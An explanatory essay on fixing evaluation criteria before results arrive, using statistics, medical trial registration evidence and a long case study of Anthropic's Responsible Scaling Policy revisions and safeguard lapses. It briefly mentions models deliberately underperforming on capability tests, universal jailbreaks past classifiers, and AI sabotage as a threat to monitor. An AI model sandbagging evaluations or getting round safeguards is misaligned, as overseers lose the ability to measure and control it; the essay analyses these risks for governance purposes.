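# Fixing criteria before results arrive in AI safety decisions

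## Why the time at which a criterion is set matters

A criterion fixed in advance is a threshold, a task scope or a test of success that someone writes down before knowing the results it will be used to judge. AI companies use such criteria to decide whether a new model needs stronger protection before release. Researchers use them to decide what an experiment has found, and people who deploy AI agents use them to decide which systems an agent may access and what counts as finishing the job. Post hoc revision means setting, changing or reinterpreting a criterion when the relevant results are already in or largely foreseeable.

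For the most capable models, these criteria are mostly in frontier safety frameworks, the policies companies publish on which AI capabilities call for which safeguards. Safeguards are measures that reduce risk from a model, such as misuse filters, monitoring, and protection of the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve frameworks published as of December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that nine of them set capability thresholds, which are described levels of ability at which the framework requires a response. All twelve provide for updates, so every company that set thresholds can also change them.

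Regulators now build on these documents. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, signatories should define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers their thresholds.

Painter (2025), METR's policy director, described the thresholds as conditional red lines in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* and gave a reason for setting them early. People who expect dangerous AI soon and people who doubt it will ever come can accept the same rule, because it requires no action if the doubters are right. That agreement is presumably easiest to reach before a test result shows whose product the rule will delay.

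### From threat to decision

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a safety evaluation usually proceeds. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tests (measurable tasks that stand in for a dangerous capability they cannot test directly), try to get the model to do the tasks, and trigger an action if it succeeds. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends that evaluators start earlier, by establishing whose decision the test will inform, and that they set the level at which the capability becomes dangerous before designing the test.

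For biological weapons, the threat is that someone with little training makes a known pathogen with a model's help. In the version that METR excerpts, OpenAI's framework sets the threshold at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. Evaluators can't test this by letting a novice build a weapon, so they use a proxy, such as questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. Someone then judges whether the model's score puts it over the threshold, and the company releases the model, adds safeguards or holds it back.

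There is room for discretion at every step. The list of threats may omit a route that nobody thought of. The threshold has a fixed baseline, 2021, but someone must still decide how much help is "meaningful". Microsoft deliberately chose qualitative thresholds to stay flexible while understanding of these risks develops. Barnett and Thiergart explain that failing the proxy test is reassuring only if a model must be able to pass it in order to do the dangerous thing. The score also depends on elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's best performance with better prompts, tools or further training. It will be low if the tester gives up early or the model deliberately underperforms. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, adds that a different scoring rule or sampling method will change the measured rate of harm even when the model stays the same.

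Even when a model's score is agreed, a company must still decide how to respond. Ruling out a threshold means concluding from evidence that the model has not reached it. If the evidence is too weak for that, the company can use precautionary activation, which means applying the threshold's safeguards without finding that the model crossed it. The response to a borderline score depends on which of these is the default, and a company that has not chosen a default beforehand will have to choose one when a finished model is waiting to be released.

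Gekker and colleagues therefore want the argument over thresholds to happen in the design phase. They say a good threshold is convenient to measure, corresponds closely to the threat, and is easy to resolve, meaning that experts looking at the results would agree on whether the model exceeds it. They regard disagreement during design as far less damaging than a dispute over the final assessment.

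### How a choice of analyses changes the odds

A small calculation shows how much the timing can matter even when nobody cheats. Suppose that a score of 50 or more means danger, that a model's true score is 52, and that measurement error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4. A single analysis will wrongly put the model below 50 whenever the error is more than half a standard deviation below zero (less than −2), which happens about 31% of the time.

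A tester might instead run five independent analyses and choose which one to report after seeing the results. The chance that all five come out at 50 or above is 0.69⁵, or about 0.16. So in about 84% of cases at least one analysis falls below 50, and the tester can report that one. Each of the five may be defensible on its own. This can happen without any intent, because it is enough for the tester to look for mistakes after a worrying score and stop looking after a comforting one.

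Running extra analyses is a problem when the tester chooses among them after seeing the results. If the tester had committed in advance to averaging all five, the error would shrink, and the average would fall below 50 only about 13% of the time. Committing to treat the model as dangerous if any analysis reached 50 would cut the chance of a false pass to about 0.3%, but would also produce many false alarms for models that are truly safe. Raising the threshold after seeing the results also makes a false pass more likely. If the tester runs one analysis and then raises the threshold from 50 to 54, the chance of a pass goes from 31% to 69%.

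Analyses of the same model outputs share much of their error, so five of them give an evaluator less freedom to pick a favourable result than five independent ones would. But evaluators usually have many more than five to choose from. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and data handling, the measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. The cost of recruiting people limits this kind of search in human studies, but trying another configuration with AI agents takes seconds and costs pennies, and the published paper doesn't show the abandoned ones.

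Safety benchmark results can also depend on choices the researcher makes in the analysis. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran 60,112 scored evaluations of six models and listed 29 such choices. One was how to judge the models' answers. Using a simple keyword rule instead of a language model would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

### The evidence from medicine

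Medical researchers faced this problem earlier and addressed it with preregistration. They publish a dated record of a study's hypotheses, measures and planned analysis before anyone sees the data. A registered trial names a primary endpoint, the one outcome that researchers will use to judge the trial's result.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on. All of the later trials and none of the earlier ones had registered before publication.

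Registration is a plausible cause of the decline partly because 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than their main outcome. If the investigators had been free to choose their main outcome at the end, as many as 14 of the 25 could have reported success, almost exactly the rate among the earlier trials. Kaplan and Irvin also checked some other explanations. The later trials did not face tougher comparisons, since 64% of them used a placebo, compared with 60% of the earlier ones. Industry support, which 23 of the 25 later trials had, should have made positive results more likely.

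Still, the study cannot isolate the effect of registration. Registration began at the same time for every trial in the sample, so there are no unregistered trials from the later period to compare. Ordinary heart care was also improving, which left less for a new drug to add, and the institute had become more directly involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot infer a cause.

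Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016), in *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, made a fairer comparison by looking at trials of the same treatment question. Starting from 322 trials in 67 meta-analyses, they found that trials not registered in advance tended to show larger benefits. The ratio of odds ratios was 0.81, where 1 would mean no difference, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.02, so the difference could be due to chance. They chose not to enlarge the sample afterwards because their results would have driven that decision. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?*, a study of 169 acupuncture trials, found no benefit from registration. In that study, 58% of the trials registered in advance had significant results, compared with 51% of the rest.

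Part of the reason may be that researchers register one outcome and publish another. The systematic review *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* found a median discrepancy rate of 31% for primary outcomes. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* found a rate of 33.4%, and the trials that changed their outcome reported larger effects. *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer* found that 23 of 101 trials switched outcomes and none of the 23 mentioned it. The evidence from medicine therefore supports a more modest claim than the fall from 17 of 30 to 2 of 25 suggests. Registration makes a switch detectable, and it constrains researchers to the extent that someone compares the registry with the paper.

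### When a criterion should change

A rule set early is written with less knowledge, and keeping to it can be a worse mistake than changing it. Its wording may turn out to be ambiguous, or it may measure the wrong thing. Gringras registered a set of test items for sycophancy (a model's habit of agreeing with the user), then realised that they did not test a safety property at all. Gringras added a proper sycophancy benchmark in an addendum to the registration and kept the old items as a control.

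Criteria also become obsolete. Many safety claims infer that a model lacks a dangerous skill because it failed a hard task. Painter warned in February 2025 that such arguments were getting harder to make, because models were catching up with tasks that had taken months to design. Once every model passes a test, the test can no longer show that any of them lacks the skill, and a company that kept it would have to find other evidence or treat every model as dangerous.

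Revisions differ in what they do to the demand. The table uses the danger line of 50 from the calculation above.

| Revision | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying | An ambiguity goes, and the intended demand stays | The company adds that a score of exactly 50 counts as dangerous |
| Tightening | More results trigger the response | The line moves from 50 to 45 |
| Loosening | Fewer results trigger the response | The line moves from 50 to 55 |
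| Replacing | A different measure takes over | A trial with human novices supersedes the question set |
| Reinterpreting | The text stays and its application changes | Staff decide that the line applies only to models without internet access |

How a change to a criterion should be labelled depends on the circumstances. Clarifying how to treat a score of exactly 50 is harmless when no model has that score, but it decides the case if a model has just scored 50. Replacing a test can conceal a loosening because the old and new scales have no common unit, though running both tests on one model would expose it. Reinterpreting a criterion is the hardest change to catch because the document's wording stays the same. In medicine, *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* lists similar changes: dropping a registered outcome, adding an unregistered one, demoting or promoting an outcome,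 and changing when researchers measure it.

Timing is also a matter of degree. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), researchers forecast how OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking would behave in use. They registered their forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. On April 20, after release but before looking at the outcomes, they registered new forecasts from an improved method without changing the hypotheses, scoring rule or statistical tests. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected an error in some of the registered estimates. Because the outcomes could have influenced this correction, unlike the April change, readers have to judge it on its merits, which they can do only because the researchers dated and described each step.

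Disclosing a change can also show how much it mattered. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of what language models leave out of medical answers, reports its registered tests beside the final analysis. The registration excluded empty answers, but the final analysis counted those from GPT-5.2 as harmful and scored them 4, against a threshold of 0.5. Under the registered rule, five of the six models met the first hypothesis and GPT-5.2 narrowly missed it, so readers can see which conclusion depends on the change.

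### What evaluation researchers want fixed in advance

Gringras calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. Several recent proposals would change that, and they ask for different degrees of commitment.

The lightest requirement is disclosure. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. A report earns full credit if it gives the scores that would rule a capability in or out and states whether the evaluators chose them before or after the run. It should also name the evidence that would have overturned its conclusion, and state whether the company registered that interpretation publicly or with a credible third party. In one of the standard's model answers, a score under 60%, the level of human novices, is strong evidence against the capability, and any higher score means more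 testing is needed. Companies may change an interpretation later if they acknowledge the change. The standard also allows a company to choose its threshold after the run, as long as the company discloses that it did so.

Vaccaro goes further, with a template in which researchers fix the exact model version, full prompts, settings, rules for excluding answers, primary outcome and decision rule. They also report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, because a registered prompt may have been chosen through an unreported search. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 52 papers on evaluation practice, likewise includes a public protocol with thresholds and decision rules, and a record of deviations. It leaves such commitments out of the fields that its own platform fills, because published results contain little evidence of them.

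In AI research, a registration date means little if the researcher could have run the model privately the day before. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) suggests registering the analysis and then running it on the first eligible model released afterwards. In tests on two tasks where the true effect was zero, about 73% of the configurations that produced a false effect on one model failed to do so on the next. In the paper's own preregistered trial, six of seven failed to carry over. A company could get the same protection with little effort by writing the criterion for judging its next model before training that model.

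A laboratory can also calculate before a test how much evidence a pass would provide, as Kaur shows. Suppose a model gives no harmful reply to 520 prompts. If the question is whether it does harm in 1% of cases or 0.5%, this result shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the question is whether the rate is 0.1% or 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3. A company can therefore know beforehand that such a test will not rule out a rare catastrophe. Barnett and Thiergart draw the strictest conclusion, that developers should publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, that outside experts should review them, and that development should stop where the justification is inadequate.

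Five questions allow a comparison between cases as different as the release of a model and a programmer's instructions to an agent. The first is what the decision-maker fixed. The second is how precisely they fixed it, meaning whether two outsiders with the same result would reach the same verdict. The third is who could change the criterion, and whether a company could do so alone or only with the consent of someone outside. External review, in which an outside body with access to the evidence assesses a company's safety claim, is relevant here only if the reviewer's disagreement has some effect. The fourth is when the criterion changed and what the decision-maker knew by then. The order of events does not establish a motive, so the dates should be read alongside the decision-maker's own explanation. The fifth is what followed, whether a release, a delay, a correction or some harm that the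 original criterion would have prevented.

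## Anthropic's biological weapons threshold and the safeguards tied to it

Anthropic has had a frontier safety framework for longer than any other company. Its Responsible Scaling Policy dates from September 19, 2023, and reached its ninth version in July 2026. Every version addresses the risk that a model helps someone make a biological or chemical weapon, so readers can compare how the policy treats that risk across almost three years of revisions.

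### AI Safety Levels

The 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic modeled on the biosafety levels of American laboratories that handle pathogens. ASL-1 covered systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but gave no better help than a search engine, and Anthropic placed its own models there. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook, or if it showed a low level of autonomy. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined.

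Each level came with requirements for storing a model and for releasing it. At ASL-3, Anthropic had to protect the weights well enough that attackers without state backing were unlikely to steal them and even a state would find the theft expensive. Before release, expert red-teamers (people who attack a system to expose its weaknesses) had to try to get the model to help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic promised not to deploy the model if the red-teamers found a meaningful risk.

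Because ASL-4 had no definition, Anthropic promised to write the evaluations for each level by the time it developed models of the level below. The tests for ASL-4 therefore had to exist before an ASL-3 model did. This promise addressed post hoc revision more directly than any other part of the policy, because it required Anthropic to set the next threshold before it had a model near it.

Anthropic dropped the promise in version 2.1, on March 31, 2025, 52 days before it first put ASL-3 into effect. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that keeping the promise would add needless complexity, since capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Anthropic instead committed to reconsidering its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This commitment is weaker on timing, because an upgrade happens when a model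 already needs it. Still, version 2.1 partly met the original promise by adding a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. A description of the next biological danger therefore existed when ASL-3 took effect, but Anthropic was no longer required to produce tests for it.

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy withdrew the company's promise to pause. It also stopped defining future safety levels by lists of controls, which Anthropic had come to see as "overly rigid". Anthropic now describes the argument for safety that a developer should be able to make. It still uses the term ASL-3 for protections already in place.

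### The shortfalls of the first year

When Anthropic issued version 2.0 on October 15, 2024, it also reviewed its first year under the policy and published four cases in which it had not followed the rules exactly. Anthropic (2026) keeps the list in its public log of policy updates.

| What the 2023 policy required | What Anthropic did | What it changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations every three months | Finished the latest round three days late | Clarified the interval and extended it to six months |
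| Specified placeholder tasks for testing autonomy | Used other tasks without first amending the policy | Removed the ambiguity about whether an amendment was necessary |
| Serious elicitation of each model's abilities | Left basic techniques out of some tests | Began to track such gaps systematically |
| Tests that give warning with a sixfold safety buffer | Designed no tests for the buffer in one domain | Replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates |

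The three-day delay matters little in itself. Anthropic used the time to improve its elicitation, and it had found that the short interval between tests made teams prioritize frequency over quality. It also believed that its new autonomy tasks better measured the policy's benchmark of work that takes an expert two to eight hours.

The missing elicitation techniques are more worrying because leaving them out can only make a model look weaker. One was best-of-N sampling, in which the tester takes the best of several answers. A model that solves a task on 30% of attempts will solve it at least once in five independent attempts about 83% of the time, and a determined user can make five attempts. The other was chain-of-thought prompting, which gets the model to reason in writing before it answers. Anthropic thought it unlikely that the tests had substantially underestimated the model, and had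 recorded the omissions in an internal report.

The safety buffer had to cover a model's growth between two tests. Anthropic measured that growth in effective compute, which combines the computing power used for training with gains in efficiency, and it tested at every fourfold increase. If a test triggered a warning when a model was a factor of six below the danger level, the model could grow fourfold before the next test and still be below that level by a factor of 1.5. Without knowing the buffer's size, nobody could tell whether the interval between tests was safe. Anthropic admitted that its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence and that it had relied on observation and rough forecasts, so the sixfold figure was more precise than its methods could support.

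Two of the four remedies loosened a numerical requirement. Anthropic judged that all four lapses had posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of its compliance. Both conclusions may be right, but a company that relaxes a requirement after missing it should expect outsiders to ask whether it would have done so anyway. Outsiders can ask this about Anthropic only because it published the lapses.

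Version 2.0 also changed what counted as passing. Under the original policy, Anthropic specified its evaluations beforehand and its board approved them. The new version required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. Anthropic argued that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too strict, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The change put the burden of proof on the company, which is an improvement on waiting for a model to fail a test, but outsiders could no longer know in advance which result would make the case fail.

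### May 2025

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic issued version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which changed a footnote on the attackers that the ASL-3 security standard does not have to stop. On May 22, the company released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 for the first time.

Before the amendment, the only insiders the standard explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The amended standard excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders, so either trait was enough. The security measures no longer had to stop a skilled engineer who steals the weights for money, or an unskilled employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service.

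Anthropic called this a minor revision. It reasoned that the biological danger at this level comes from many people using a model without its safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak (a single method of getting around the safeguards on almost any question) is more likely than theft to make that possible. Few employees could steal a model, so protecting against them would hardly change the risk.

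The argument is coherent but has a gap. If a single thief published the weights, anyone with suitable hardware could run the model without its filters. The case for the exclusion therefore depends on how likely a single theft is, which cannot be determined just from the small number of employees capable of it.

Critics objected mainly to the timing. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, wrote the day after the release that a company should not lower its standard at the last minute to meet it. He also doubted that the change was minor, because outsiders did not know what share of the staff had the access that put them in the excluded group.

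The eight days between the amendment and the release do not establish a motive, and Anthropic did publish the change before relying on it. But its reasoning was about the nature of the threat, not any test of Opus 4, so it could have made the same argument in October 2024, when it had already clarified which attackers the standard covered. Under the old wording, Anthropic would have had to show that it could stop skilled insiders acting alone, delay the activation, or release the model with an admitted shortfall. It loosened the standard when it could foresee the case the change would govern. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's latest assessment, notes that the ASL-3 protections still exclude sophisticated insiders, as well as states with novel attacks.

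The deployment safeguards have a better record. The threshold for requiring them was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Opus 4 because the evidence, including its own trial of biological assistance, meant it could no longer rule out this ability, though it had not concluded that the model had it. Anthropic took this precaution even though stricter filters block some legitimate scientists and it could have argued that an unproven danger required no action.

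It had also announced what it would build. In October 2024, Anthropic described four planned layers of protection against misuse:

- access controls suited to different groups of users
- classifiers, which are separate AI models that screen questions and answers as they pass
- slower monitoring of conversations afterwards
- rapid response to newly discovered jailbreaks

The description was explicitly non-binding. Seven months later, the company's report on its ASL-3 deployment safeguards covered all four. Anthropic had also added threat intelligence work and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding ways past the filters. The deadline seems to have helped. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic counts this kind of "forcing function" among the successes of earlier versions, because safety work that needs several teams tends to lose out to commercial priorities without one.

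The current policy commits Anthropic to maintaining or improving these protections, with classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, but lets it adjust what they block. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company retrained the biology classifier of Claude Fable 5, a public model, to block far fewer harmless requests. Anthropic consulted internal and external experts and checked that the new version still generally caught harmful material and research with both peaceful and hostile uses. Classifiers that block ordinary biology questions are also a problem, and a company that could never correct them would have a reason to make the first version weak.

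### The threshold for novel weapons

By 2026, Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns known weapons and people with basic training, much like the threshold that led to ASL-3. CB-2 concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and concluded that it had probably crossed CB-1, according to hugobowne's summary of the system card (the safety testing document that accompanies a release) in *CB Threat Models*. After that, the open question for Anthropic's most capable models was whether they crossed CB-2.

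Seven weeks later, on May 26, Anthropic issued version 3.3, which reworded CB-2. The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic explains that the model would let a well-resourced team carry out the whole project when it would otherwise have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Footnotes define the team as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, put the number of specialists in the hundreds, and set the baseline as a world where the best AI models available are those of 2023.

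Anthropic said it changed the wording to "better track the threat model of concern". There is a good case for this. Capable models speed up nearly all intellectual work, so "significantly help" might eventually describe any such model. The new text also gives an outside assessor more detail about whom the model is helping and what to compare it with. But a model must be much more capable to meet the new text's central condition, since an assistant can greatly help a team without being able to replace its most important member.

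The change in wording affected the verdict on real models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, covers the company's models as of July 15. The most capable were Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 but is available only by invitation, and an unreleased system called Model 2. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledged in the report that its models may provide significant uplift, or extra ability, to the relevant threat actors, but concluded that they do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, the same finding would have made it hard to rule out CB-2, and with Opus 4 the company had treated a threshold it could not rule out as if the model had crossed it.

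The revision probably had little effect on safeguards. In the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic found that the model met CB-1 but not CB-2, yet it introduced protective measures for both, as gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk* points out. The revision had a larger effect on what Anthropic had to disclose. For models past CB-2, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4, the fourth of five levels that the research organisation RAND has proposed for protecting weights. It does not commit to following this recommendation unilaterally, but its Risk Reports must discuss whether it has crossed each threshold and whether it meets the matching standard. Because Anthropic's security is still at ASL-3, a finding that a model had crossed CB-2 would have required the company to report a shortfall, but would not have required a delay.

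The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that a model substituting for scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic now considers only that one. He expects any leading laboratory to rewrite a threshold when a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act cautiously when a model is plainly dangerous but technically below the threshold. He would rather companies honour a threshold even when they think the case should not count, because people in a hurry to release a product are good at finding such exceptions. He accepts some loosening, since a rule that can never become more lenient will be lenient from the start, but he wants a much higher bar for loosening a rule while a case is pending.

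On the substance, thezvi is closer to Anthropic than this suggests. He is not much troubled by a model that speeds up a task by a factor of 1.42, a figure from one study of 2025 models. He worries mostly about people gaining abilities they could not otherwise have had, which is close to the new test. The strongest objection is therefore to the procedure. Anthropic changed the threshold while it had a series of increasingly capable models to judge, and gave a one-line reason in its changelog. With little extra work, it could have reported verdicts under both wordings for a transitional period, which would have shown how much of the "not crossed" finding came from the models and how much from the new wording.

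The new threshold is also difficult to test. Before releasing a later model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again concluded that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, by the review group MCNAIR, found that this decision rested largely on the model's failure to show strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated advice when people tested it. These tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons, so the choice of experts could change the outcome. gentic.news says that thresholds this hard to measure are generally biased towards "not crossed", and suggests intermediate warning levels that would take effect on weaker evidence.

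Version 3.3 also refined the rule on when Anthropic must publish an analysis of a new model between its regular Risk Reports. Under the earlier rule, if Anthropic released a significantly more capable model, it had to publish a discussion of how the model changed the previous assessment. The post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* alleges that the company broke this rule with Mythos Preview, which the system card described as significantly more capable than the last model Anthropic had analysed.

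No outside party had to agree to any of these amendments. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them. They must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which selects some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in it, but the trust cannot veto the changes.

### Eleven months without the classifiers

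The August Risk Report also disclosed that one of the promised safeguards, blocking classifiers for biological weapons, did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms until April 2026. Anthropic had introduced the classifiers with the models it released in May 2025. Contractors use these platforms to talk to models and rate their answers. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, and that most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

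The cause was a software setting for internal use that switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nothing reached the reviewers who might have noticed. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic conceded that many of these vendors had no screening that could stop even the low-skilled attackers covered by CB-1. It thought such an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor, for example as a red-teamer.

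Anthropic's rules allowed exceptions to blocking. Since version 2.0, the ASL-3 standard had let the company use lighter safeguards for internal work and sufficiently trusted users, as long as it combined access controls with monitoring. The feedback platforms met neither condition, because they had weak vetting and no working record of suspicious traffic. The company had tested how well its classifiers resisted attack, but those tests did not cover traffic that never passed through the classifiers.

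To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people sent during those months. The search produced 1,197 high-risk transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, leaving 62. Staff read all 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to rud.is, serious help with a weapon would take repeated exchanges over weeks.

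The search is fairly reassuring about the 62 transcripts but less so about the red-teamers. Anthropic had named red-teaming as a way to gain access, and a dangerous question would look most normal in that job. Finding nothing in a random 30 of the red-teamers' 378 transcripts is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with about 35 of the 378 being bad. Reading the other 348 would have been a small task compared with searching 133 million exchanges.

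When Anthropic assessed the danger from known weapons in its first Risk Report, in February 2026, the classifiers were still off for these contractors because it had not considered the platforms a source of risk. It has now raised the rating for that period from "very low" to "low". Unlike the changes to CB-2 and the insider footnote, this revision went against the company's interest, and Anthropic explained the new fact that prompted it. It also said the discovery made other, similar gaps more likely. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an external review of these reports since April, and thezvi, who praises Anthropic for disclosing the failure at all, thinks the Trust should do so for the next one.

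## Anthropic's promise to pause and the graded goals that replaced it

Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons were part of a broader promise. Until February 2026, the company said it would stop training or releasing more powerful models if it could not protect them well enough.

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) wrote that it would "commit to pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for their level. If a test showed that a model in training was close to the next level and the protections were not ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. It could resume if it found that the test was set too cautiously, but only after writing new tests and updating the policy. Otherwise, training would stay stopped until the protections existed. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so it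 could afford a pause.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the change, describes a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. By then the response had more steps, starting with temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of a model's answers. If those were not enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete weights it could not secure, and it would pause the training of any model at least as capable. It thought it would rarely need these stronger measures. Anthropic had dropped the promise about finances, but it still planned to rehearse a pause and to warn people inside the company that one might happen.

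### The escape clause

The promise always had an exception. In 2023, Anthropic said it could loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe, if AI could help to stop it. Anthropic would do this only in consultation with governments. It added in a footnote that the catastrophic risk from other companies' models did not make such a risk acceptable in its own.

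Williams and Freund, researchers at GovAI, which studies AI governance, point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic broadened the exception in version 2.0, in October 2024. The new clause let Anthropic lower its own safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own systems, and press the US government to regulate.

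After this change, Anthropic could set aside its promise if a competitor was careless, and it no longer had to consult a government first. The exception was in a footnote, and Anthropic left it out of both the policy's summary and the changelog's list of the most notable changes.

### What version 3.0 changed

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, listing both for each kind of danger.

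| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all leading developers |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that neither use nor theft of a model makes catastrophe significantly more likely |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Extend those protections to more uses and share findings with policymakers | Make the same argument for better-equipped attackers, probably with SL4 security |
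| Sabotage by AI systems | Report on the models' abilities, their tendencies and how the company monitors them | Make a strong argument that the systems will not commit sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe |
| Automated research | Carry out a list of safety projects and publish Risk Reports with outside review | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed users, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

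Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. Williams and Freund note that it also removed nuclear and radiological weapons and references to cyber operations from the policy without explanation. They describe the main change as one of starting point, with Anthropic now beginning from lighter future safeguards and adding to them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The old policy started from strict safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if competitors did not match them.

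Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a model that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and it must then do at least as well. The promise does not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, which it could do without a policy.

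One part of version 3.0 is stricter than the old escape clause. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by comparing the risk from its models with the risk from other developers, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. Under the old clause, Anthropic only had to consult the trust.

### The reasons and the objections

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that he had been pushing for the change for about a year. He says he wanted policies that would push companies to build safeguards, give regulators something to copy and create more agreement about the risks, and that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. But he accepts that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had committed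 to pause even if other companies didn't, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

Anthropic's main argument is that risk depends on every developer. If one company stops and the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do useful safety research. Williams and Freund agree that this problem is real. However, it was foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic refused to treat other companies' models as an excuse. Anthropic says it had hoped governments would act as the dangers became clear, but that the political climate turned towards competitiveness and growth instead. Karnofsky gives this less weight, saying that the poor prospects for regulation had been clear for some time and that he mainly wanted to correct design flaws.

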